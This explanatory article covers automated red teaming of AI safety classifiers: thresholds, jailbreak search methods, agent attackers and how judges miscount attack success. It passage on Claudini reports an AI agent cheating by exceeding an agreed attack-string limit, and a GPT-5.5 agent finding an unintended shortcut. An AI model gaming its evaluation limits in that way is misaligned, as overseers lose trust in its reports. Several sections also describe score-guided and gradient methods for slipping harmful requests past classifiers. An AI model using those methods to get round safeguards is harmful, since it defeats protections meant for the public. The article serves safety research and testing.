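# Automated red teaming of AI safety classifiers: adaptive attackers and how their success is measured

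## What safety classifiers do and why they are attacked on purpose

A safety classifier is an AI model that checks the inputs or outputs of another AI system and blocks what it scores as harmful. Developers put classifiers around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, because a model that can help with chemistry homework may also be able to give detailed information about chemical weapons. The classifier is usually a smaller language model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden text. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes an early classifier that Meta released for anyone to use. It has seven billion parameters and sorts both users' prompts and a chatbot's replies by type of risk. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, now uses classifiers against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks.

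Some people try to get past these classifiers because they want the forbidden help. Others do it for the developer, or with its consent, to find weaknesses first, and they increasingly use programs that write the attacks themselves. How well a classifier performs in these tests depends on the threshold the developer set, what the attacker could see and how long the attacker kept trying.

### Score and threshold

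A safety classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. A fixed rule then compares the score s(x) of a text x with a threshold τ. It blocks x if s(x) ≥ τ and lets it pass otherwise. Some systems also send uncertain cases to review, as *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language chatbots, does with requests its classifier cannot place with confidence.

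Eight invented requests show what happens when the threshold moves.

| Request (invented) | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 0.95 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Harmful, politely worded | 0.80 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Harmful, lightly disguised | 0.55 | blocked | blocked | passes |
| Harmful, heavily disguised | 0.35 | blocked | passes | passes |
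| Toxicologist's question about a poison | 0.60 | blocked | blocked | passes |
| Nurse's question about an overdose | 0.40 | blocked | passes | passes |
| Chemistry homework | 0.15 | passes | passes | passes |
| Recipe for bread | 0.05 | passes | passes | passes |
| **Harmful requests missed** | | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| **Harmless requests blocked** | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold gets both bottom rows to zero, because the toxicologist's question scores higher than two of the harmful requests. Moving the threshold swaps one kind of error for the other, and only a better classifier could put the requests in the right order. An attacker looks for a wording that keeps the harmful content but scores below the threshold.

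A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it wrongly blocks. In the table it runs from 50% down to zero, but a commercial product can tolerate only a very low rate, since nearly everything its users type is harmless. A service with a million harmless exchanges a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them at a false positive rate of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. Developers therefore often decide first how many wrongful blocks they can accept, then set the threshold to match. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's study of its own classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats.

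A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because a classifier can catch most harmful conversations by flagging nearly everything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after replying. The method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%.

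A threshold is also easy to get wrong and easy to change. Many safeguard models come with a default of 0.5. When *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tried other values on tests in Southeast Asian languages, two widely used models did best at around 0.1, on a measure that combines how much harm a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) found the usual trade-off in a detector for models that handle both images and text, with higher thresholds leading to fewer false refusals and more successful attacks. The detector's operators can change the threshold without retraining it. An attack success rate therefore applies to a classifier at one threshold, and may be quite different at another.

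Setting a classifier's threshold requires a judgement about which kind of error is worse. In its post on redeploying Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. It says it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Users experience the margin as refusals of reasonable requests. In biology, Anthropic accepted many such errors because misuse could be catastrophic, and the system sends the blocked requests to a less capable model.

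### Input, output and the whole exchange

Classifiers also differ in what they read. An input classifier reads only the user's request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model starts to answer. If it works, the main model never generates the harmful text, but the classifier has to predict from the request alone what the answer would contain.

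An output classifier reads the model's answers. Chat products show answers as the model produces them, so the classifier must assess them before they are complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that gives a new score after every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer when a score crosses the threshold.

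A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content when the request has set up a code in which innocent words stand for dangerous ones. An exchange classifier catches many of these cases by scoring the answer together with the request that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced an input and an output classifier with a single exchange classifier, which used about 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute by adding a lightweight first stage that screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part, roughly a tenth, to a stronger classifier. The first stage can have a low threshold without disrupting users because flagging an exchange only sends it to the stronger classifier.

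All of these are separate from the model's own trained refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the research, gives the example of training Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. The model writes such a refusal itself, with no separate score to inspect or threshold to adjust, and changing how it refuses means training it again. A classifier can be changed without changing the model. An attacker has to get past both in the finished product, so testing only one of them does not give attackers' success rate against the product. There may also be further layers, such as the access controls and offline monitoring that Anthropic lists alongside its classifiers for cybersecurity.

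### Jailbreaks, red teams and what the attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Many jailbreaks work for only one question or a few. A universal jailbreak works, with little change, across many different harmful requests, so it in effect removes the model's safeguards. Developers worry about universal jailbreaks most because, as Sharma and colleagues explain, someone without training who wants to carry out a complex scientific process needs help at many steps and cannot check the answers, so a jailbreak that works for only one question is of little use to them.

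Definitions differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues require success on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, while Cunningham and colleagues, restating the definition a year later, require a majority. A jailbreak that worked on six out of ten queries would be universal under the later definition but probably not under the earlier one.

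Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, either with its owner's consent or for research. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to simulations in the 1960s with which the US military tried to anticipate Soviet threats. In automated red teaming, a program or an AI model writes and improves the attacks. The simplest tests need no red team, because a tester just replays a fixed list of known attacks, called a static test set, against each new defence. An adaptive attacker changes its attack in response to the defence it faces. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that only tests with adaptive attackers can support a claim that a defence is robust.

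How well an attacker can adapt depends on what comes back after each try. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **Full knowledge**, or white-box access. The attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to a text would push the score down.
- **Scores only.** The attacker cannot look inside, but every submitted text comes back with its numbers.
- **Final outputs only.** The attacker sees an answer or a block and nothing else, which is the position of an ordinary user.

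An attacker who sees a classifier's scores can learn much more from each attempt than one who sees only whether the request was blocked. Suppose the classifier blocks requests that score above 0.5, and an attacker rewrites a request so that its score falls from 0.95 to 0.55. An attacker who sees the scores can tell that the rewrite helped and continue in the same direction, while one who sees only that both versions were blocked learns almost nothing.

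Real tests often mix levels of access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, attacked the company's classifiers. Anthropic gave them the classifier scores, documents on the design of the safeguards, and versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. It found that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. A defence that survives testers who can see its scores has passed a harder test than it will face from the public, but a flaw those testers find might take an outsider much longer to discover.

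### From typed prompts to programs that write them

The first large efforts relied on people to write attacks by hand. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for Anthropic, most of them through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers held open-ended conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it say harmful things. At each turn they picked the worse of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They produced 38,961 attacks, but about 80% came from roughly 50 people, so the collection mostly reflects the ideas of that small group.

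One of the defences in that study was a forerunner of today's output classifiers. At each turn the system drafted sixteen replies, a second model scored them for harmlessness, and the worker saw only the best two. Of the four kinds of chatbot tested, the one with this defence was the hardest to attack at every model size. It tended to stay harmless by being evasive, an early example of the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness that a classifier's threshold now controls.

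Earlier the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had automated the attacks. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, had one language model write questions, put each question to a chatbot, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. (The classifier was judging the attacks rather than guarding the chatbot, but it had the same weakness, since lowering its threshold meant fewer missed replies but more false alarms.) Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question-writer to provoke offensive replies, its best version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It was repeating one approach that worked, so its high success rate came with poor coverage of the chatbot's weaknesses.

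Attack programs have since improved. By September 2025, the government testers who worked with Anthropic had built a program that repeatedly revised a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. In November 2026, Anthropic presented Anvil, an automated red teamer that the company says outperformed human testers in several of its own tests, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

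### Why developers want the attacks before release

Perez and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as a warning. Microsoft took it down after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the bank Capital One, argues that developers can guard only against attacks they have identified, so they should look for them before releasing a system to the public. Finding an attack early also leaves time for a thorough repair. After government testers built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoding, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than patching only the one example.

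Extensive testing before release does not rule out later reports of jailbreaks, as the launch of Fable 5 showed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, government bodies and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. On June 12, 2026, the US government nevertheless ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. It understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak had been used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known.

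Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report, disputed that there had been a jailbreak. In remarks collected on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, she held that the testers had made ordinary defensive requests and that the model was working as intended. The government lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The model came back with a new classifier that blocks the disputed technique "in over 99% of cases" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers only one known technique, and attackers can try others.

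## How an automated attacker searches

Most automated attackers run the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps: the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes new ones. A mathematical procedure, a specially trained language model, or an AI agent that plans its own work can run this loop.

### The four steps

The proposing step takes the target request (the one harmful request the attacker is trying to get answered) and the results of earlier attempts, and produces a batch of new candidates. It fails when the candidates are so alike that the attacker learns nothing from them, or when they drift, meaning they change so much to get past the classifier that they no longer ask for anything harmful. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate check that finds and replaces candidates that have drifted.

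Scoring turns each candidate and the system's reply to it into a number. This number is only a proxy for success, and an attacker can often raise it without succeeding, which researchers call reward hacking. In one test, Nasr and colleagues scored candidates by how likely the target model was to produce a certain phrase. The attacker soon learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised the score because language models tend to echo text in their input, but the higher score showed almost nothing about the defence.

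In the selection step, the attacker reduces the scored candidates to a short list. If it keeps only the best one, it may get stuck if that candidate can't be improved further, but keeping too many wastes attempts on weak candidates.

In the updating step, the attacker uses the survivors to change what it proposes next. This step makes the attacker adaptive, but its contribution is easy to overestimate because each pass through the loop also gives the attacker another try. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents connected to business software, measured the two effects separately. Retrying raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Adapting to feedback added another 8.3 points, but with only 96 cases the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to +21, so adapting may not have helped at all.

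In a hypothetical example, a classifier blocks every request that scores 0.5 or higher, and the attacker can see the scores. The original request scores 0.95. In each round, the attacker proposes four rewrites and keeps the two with the lowest scores, provided they still ask for the same harmful thing.

| Round | Candidate | Rewritten from | Score | Same request? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
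| 1 | A | original | 0.84 | yes | kept |
| 1 | B | original | 0.88 | yes | kept |
| 1 | C | original | 0.94 | yes | dropped |
| 1 | D | original | 0.41 | no | dropped |
| 2 | E | A | 0.82 | yes | dropped |
| 2 | F | A | 0.83 | yes | dropped |
| 2 | G | B | 0.66 | yes | kept |
| 2 | H | B | 0.79 | yes | kept |
| 3 | I | G | 0.58 | yes | dropped |
| 3 | J | G | 0.46 | yes | passes |
| 3 | K | H | 0.77 | yes | dropped |
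| 3 | L | H | 0.30 | no | dropped |

Candidate J gets past the classifier on the tenth attempt, though the model behind the classifier may still refuse to answer it. D and L score lower than J but are not successes, because they have lost the harmful content. An attacker that judged candidates by the classifier's score alone would have stopped at D and counted it as a success. The example also shows why it can help to keep a second-best candidate. J came from B, although A was the best candidate of round 1. After round 2, the attacker can see from the scores that rewriting A barely helped, and it can make more changes of the kind that turned B into G.

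### How much the attacker learns from each attempt

Without the scores, the attacker would have no reason after round 2 to prefer G to A. Nasr and colleagues explain that their search method cannot measure progress when it receives only success or failure, and becomes little more than a random search.

A yes-or-no reply gives the attacker at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. If one attempt in a thousand gets through, the average reply carries about 0.011 bits, because the attacker can nearly always guess it in advance. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it could carry up to 6.7 bits.

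Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this into a formula for the number of queries an attack needs. If each reply carries I bits about what the attacker wants to know, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of failing, then the number of queries N should satisfy

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is about 6.6, so an attacker who gets 0.1 bits per reply needs at least 67 queries, and one who gets 0.2 bits needs at least 34. The formula is safer as a rule of thumb for weak signals, which are what an attacker usually gets from a good defence, than as a strict limit. It fails, for example, when the unknown is a yes or no and one reply reveals it completely. That reply carries one bit, so the attacker needs only one query, but the formula gives a minimum of seven.

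Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments fit the rule well. They attacked seven language models by jailbreaking them, extracting their hidden instructions, and recovering text that the models had been made to forget. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities behind each word needed about a hundred, and those who could read the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. For adaptive attacks, doubling the information in each reply roughly halved the number of queries needed on every model. This pattern did not hold for attackers who only paraphrased their requests, because they didn't use the extra information. The targets were chat models rather than safety classifiers, but a classifier's score gives an attacker the same kind of help as the word probabilities.

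An attacker can still search when the score is hidden. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the full text of the target's replies and had a second language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) first tests candidates on a small, freely available model and sends only the best to the real target. Both approaches give the attacker a usable score, but it may mislead because it measures something other than the defence itself.

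### Gradients, trained attackers and search

Gradient methods need white-box access. They calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of an input would move the model's output. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, dates from 2023. It adds a short string to the request and swaps the string's tokens one at a time to make a chosen reply more likely. If x is the whole input and t₁ to t_T are the tokens of the reply the attacker wants, the method tries to minimise

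L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

The loss is a number that is small when the model gives every token of the attacker's target reply a high probability. Against a safety classifier, the target reply is a verdict of "safe".

According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token string. It is also unreliable, because a gradient describes smooth changes and text can only change a whole token at a time. The resulting strings are usually gibberish and often fail on other models. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests against GPT-4o and 3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models whose parameters are not public. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on text instead.

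Reinforcement learning trains a language model to be the attacker. After each batch of attempts, training adjusts the model's parameters so that it writes more of what scored well. This method needs only the target's outputs and a way to score them, but it takes many attempts and the computing power to train the attacker. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. Reward hacking is a constant risk because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not it is a real success. Progress can also be sudden. Against one defence, the attacker had almost no success until about halfway through training, so a tester who stopped before then would have reported that the defence held. The attacker then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a precise exploit.

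Evolutionary and tree search improve a pool of candidate texts without changing the attacker's parameters. An evolutionary search mutates the better candidates and discards the rest, while a tree search explores several lines of rewriting and drops the weak ones. Both can work from the target's final outputs alone. The number of model calls varies widely between methods. PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising an attack in response to the target's replies, used about 25 calls per test case in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. TAP, which adds branching, used 25 to 30 times as many, and its success rate was between 0 and 13 percentage points higher, depending on the target.

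The main weakness of search is that it stalls. Nasr and colleagues tested their search on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, and allowed it 800 queries per case. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Results also varied widely between runs, so several fresh starts may work better than one long search.

Search can still find weaknesses in recent models that resist simpler attacks. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the Italian institute AI4I tried four families of automated attack on the two models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models blocked nearly all attacks that used a fixed disguise. After a panel of three judge models rechecked each apparent success, the strongest adaptive search had succeeded against Opus 4.8 on about 11% of the requests.

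### Agents that plan, remember and write new attacks

An AI agent can run the whole loop, choosing among different methods and recording what worked. It usually needs only the access an ordinary user has, though some methods require more. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorts automated attackers by what they keep for later use. Simple ones keep successful prompts or a trained attacker model, others keep an archive of varied attacks, and more elaborate ones keep strategies, memories and tools. Some recent systems keep whole attack programs.

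AutoRedTeamer, built by Zhou and colleagues, is an attacker with memory and tools that consists of two agents. One reads recent research on jailbreaks, turns promising ideas into working attacks, tests them and then adds them to a library. The other chooses attacks from the library for each test case, using a memory of which attacks and combinations have succeeded before.

They compared it with other attackers on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing models. The last row shows a single jailbreak that a human expert wrote and the researchers used without adapting.

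| Attacker | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model calls per test case | Calls in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% | 25–27 | none |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% | 632–762 | none |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | 3–258 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 9–16 | 82 |
| Human-written jailbreak | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% | – | – |

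AutoRedTeamer did best on Llama and Claude, tied on Mixtral and lost to AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o. It also needs fewer calls, which is at least as notable as its success rates, since AutoDAN-Turbo makes about 60,000 calls to build its strategies before it attacks. Some of AutoRedTeamer's lead on Claude may come from the human-written jailbreak, which was in its library from the start and beat the other three automated attackers on that model. The attacks its agents built did help on Llama, where the starting library of human-designed attacks reached 75%, the agents' attacks 78%, and the two together 82%.

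AutoRedTeamer mostly chooses and combines attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent rewrites the attack algorithm itself. The researchers, from institutions including the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Imperial College London, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published gradient attacks, their past results and a program for testing new ones. The agent proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it, studied the result and began again, with little human involvement.

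One target was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety classifier that anyone can download. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% of these requests past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best published method. The published methods had fitted the original request more closely but worked less well on new ones.

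In a second test, algorithms that agents had developed on smaller, unrelated models succeeded in all 50 cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time. The comparison is demanding because the researchers had also tuned the earlier methods' settings with an automatic search. They warn that new attacks can look better than they are when compared with earlier methods run on default settings.

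Most of the agents' gains came from combining parts of known attacks and adjusting their settings, and Claude did far worse without the library. Late in one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began to cheat by lengthening the added string beyond the agreed limit and searching for lucky random starting points. This lowered the loss on the practice request but did not help on requests it had never seen. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut within eight attempts. Testing a defence with such agents therefore requires a set of test cases that the agent cannot access.

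Claudini's algorithms also require the target's internal parameters, so they directly threaten classifiers that anyone can download but are much less of a threat to a classifier that runs only on a company's servers. Later systems don't need this access. *AutoRISE* (2026) has an agent rewrite a program that generates jailbreak prompts, using only ordinary calls to the target model. *RedDarwin* (2026) modifies and recombines a population of attack programs. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) turns the record of past attempts into a short written guide to which tools the attacking agent should try. The system in *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) reorganises its attacking team while working on a case, and a trained controller decides whether another change is worth making.

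If a stored attack stops working after the target changes, the tester cannot tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack no longer fits the target. Mao and colleagues therefore have their agents store an explanation of each weakness, including the conditions it depends on and the evidence that would disprove the explanation. They tested this on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running on three Chinese models. With one attempt per new case, agents using the stored explanations succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. In one of the three test environments, however, replaying the attacks published with the benchmark did slightly better than the new system.

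An attacker's success during development can be a poor guide to its success on new cases. The system in their study includes a critic, an agent that regularly reviews the findings for gaps and false successes. Removing the critic lowered the success rate by 1.5 points during the search (from 74.0% to 72.5%) but by 17.8 points on new cases.

### Finding more than one weakness

An automated attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to look for a second weakness once it has found one. In an early example from 2022, Perez and colleagues trained a model to write questions, and it put the word "invisible" in most of them. One weakness is enough for a real attacker, but a developer who wants to repair a classifier needs to know about as many as possible.

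*Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) measured whether attacks were new as well as whether they fooled the classifier. The Google team attacked the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, which websites use to moderate comments. Their test comments came in five kinds, including threats, insults and attacks on a person's identity. For each test, they held one kind back, gave the attacker 25 comments of the other kinds, and asked it for new toxic comments. They measured how many of the results fooled the classifier, how many belonged to the missing kind, and how many did both.

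No method both fooled the classifier and produced the held-back type of toxicity more than about 5% of the time. The clearest failure was a method in which a language model explained why a comment was toxic and then used the explanation to disguise it. When identity attacks were held back, this method fooled the classifier 57% of the time, the highest rate in that test, but none of the comments that fooled it were identity attacks. Another method first looked for new kinds of toxicity and then rewrote comments to fit them. It fooled the classifier 22% of the time, produced identity attacks 26% of the time, and did both 5% of the time, which is close to the 5.6% expected if the two were unrelated.

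These joint rates are rough because Lal and colleagues calculated them from samples of 50 comments, in which 5% is two or three comments. They also used a language model to decide which kind each comment belonged to, and it was wrong between 14% and 24% of the time, so some of the apparent discoveries may be labelling errors. These problems are less likely to explain the large gap between fooling the classifier and finding something new.

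Some attackers keep their candidates varied as they search. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search sorts candidates into a grid by properties such as length and keeps only the best in each cell, so copies of one successful text cannot fill the pool. Methods that seek variety can succeed less often, however. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-70B, Rainbow Teaming, a method designed for diverse attacks, had a success rate of 18%, compared with 60% for PAIR.

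Hu and colleagues, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, measured this price directly for Jailbreak-Zero. They start from 14 categories of harm rather than a fixed list of requests, and let the attacker look for any request within a category that works. Besides the average success rate they use three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of categories in which more than a tenth of the attacker's prompts succeed, after the removal of near-copies. (With several languages, each pairing of category and language counts separately.)
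- **Diversity** is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts in a category.
- **Fidelity** is a measure of how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. It compares how well a language model trained on real users' prompts predicts each kind of text, and higher values mean a closer resemblance.

The coverage measure counts a category as uncovered even when 9% of the prompts in it succeed, a rate developers would not consider safe.

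Hu and colleagues first used an attacker without special training against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and then trained the attacker in several ways.

| Attacker | Coverage | Average success rate | Diversity (topics) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid topics that had already worked | 57% | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
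| Trained on successful prompts, similar ones removed | 86% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| The same, with extra training towards realistic wording | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone more than doubled the success rate, but it slightly reduced the number of topics and made the prompts less realistic. Removing similar examples from the training data then nearly doubled the number of topics, while lowering the success rate by under four percentage points and coverage by one category. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the balance by purpose, prioritizing coverage for finding risks, diversity for producing training data, and fidelity for estimating how often real users will get harmful answers.

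The researchers also tested whether the attacker would keep finding weaknesses as the target improved. They retrained the target twice to refuse the prompts that had worked, and each time retrained the attacker on the improved target. The trained attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, but it still found about 300 topics per category. The untrained attacker's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, and its topic count fell from 196 to 165. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled which answers were harmful, so each figure also depends on that classifier's accuracy.

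## How a response is judged to be a success

A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. Automated attackers produce far more responses than people can read, so most judges are programs, and any response they misjudge is miscounted in the attack success rate.

### Getting past the classifier, getting an answer and getting help

To get dangerous help, an attacker needs the safety classifier to let the exchange through, the model to comply, and the answer to be correct and detailed enough to help someone do harm. A published success rate may refer to any of these.

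Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. The classifier lets 200 through, the model complies in 50 of those cases, and 5 of those answers would actually help the attacker do harm. A tester could report a success rate of 20%, 5% or 0.5% for the same attack. The 20% is useful to someone improving the classifier, but someone estimating the danger to the public needs the 0.5%.

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give little real help. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) cites StrongREJECT, a 2024 grading tool whose developers found that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning that the model stopped refusing but its answers had little content.

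### Five kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches a response for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts everything else as a success. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it counts garbled and off-topic replies as successes. It also misses replies that begin with a refusal and then give the help. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.1. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of these went on to supply what the attacker wanted.

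A classifier trained on responses that people labeled as harmful or harmless works best on similar responses, but attacks often produce strange ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites a judge of this kind that flagged replies consisting only of markers for an unknown word or the end of a text. A classifier is also a poor judge of attacks on itself, because it would not count a harmful answer that it had failed to block.

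Many researchers have a general language model grade responses according to written instructions. The instructions are easy to adapt to a new kind of harm, but the verdicts depend on the model and on how the instructions are worded, and they can change with the tone of a response.

A rubric lists the details that a useful answer would contain, and a person or model checks which ones are present. This comes closer to measuring how much the answer would help an attacker. But a grader may give credit for a wrong detail, or give none for a correct method that isn't in the rubric. The pass mark is also somewhat arbitrary; if it is six details out of ten, an answer with five counts as a complete failure. An expert has to write a new rubric for each target request, which keeps such tests small.

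Human experts are the best judges of whether instructions would work, but they are slow and expensive, and even they can't fully check a dangerous procedure without carrying it out. Annotators without specialist knowledge can usually tell whether a model complied but not whether its answer was right. They also make careless errors. In a check of 80 responses for Gao's study, an annotator twice marked harmful text as harmless because it followed a polite refusal.

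### How judge error changes the success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real successes that it recognizes. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, then on average the judge reports

observed rate = α × s + (1 − α) × f.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how much a reported rate can differ from the true one. A judge might, for example, have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

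| True success rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 49% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

Judge error distorts the reported success rate most where defences are strong, because nearly every attack then fails and the judge may wrongly count any of those failures as a success. At a true rate of 20%, the reported rate is only a tenth too high, but at 1% it is almost six times the true rate. Repeated attempts at the same request add more chances for false positives. Judge error also hides progress, since a developer who halves the true rate from 2% to 1% will see the reported rate fall only from 6.7% to 5.85%.

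A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

For a strong defence, however, this correction needs a very precise value of f. A reported rate of 5.85% means a true rate of 1% if f is 5%, but 2.2% if f is 4%. If f is 6%, the formula gives a true rate below zero.

The false positive rate also depends on what the failed attacks look like. Hardly any judge would mistake an empty reply for a success, but a long, evasive answer on a dangerous topic is much harder to classify. A value of f measured on one system may therefore be wrong for another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rate is still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.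 They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a harmless pattern in responses from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

### What happens when people check the judges

Gao compared four judges with human annotators on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Three people had labeled each response, and Gao took the majority vote as correct. One judge was HarmBench's own trained classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models given written instructions. The success rates in the table are calculated from Gao's other figures.

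| Judge | Harmful responses it caught | Its flags that were correct | Success rate it would report | Verdicts reversed by an added refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% | 87.5% |

The success rate for the same responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. For the last column, Gao put a refusal sentence in front of responses that the judge had correctly flagged and left the harmful text unchanged. The trained classifier almost always still flagged them, while the general models often did not. But when Gao attacked the classifier with full knowledge of its parameters, 21 of 30 verdicts changed.

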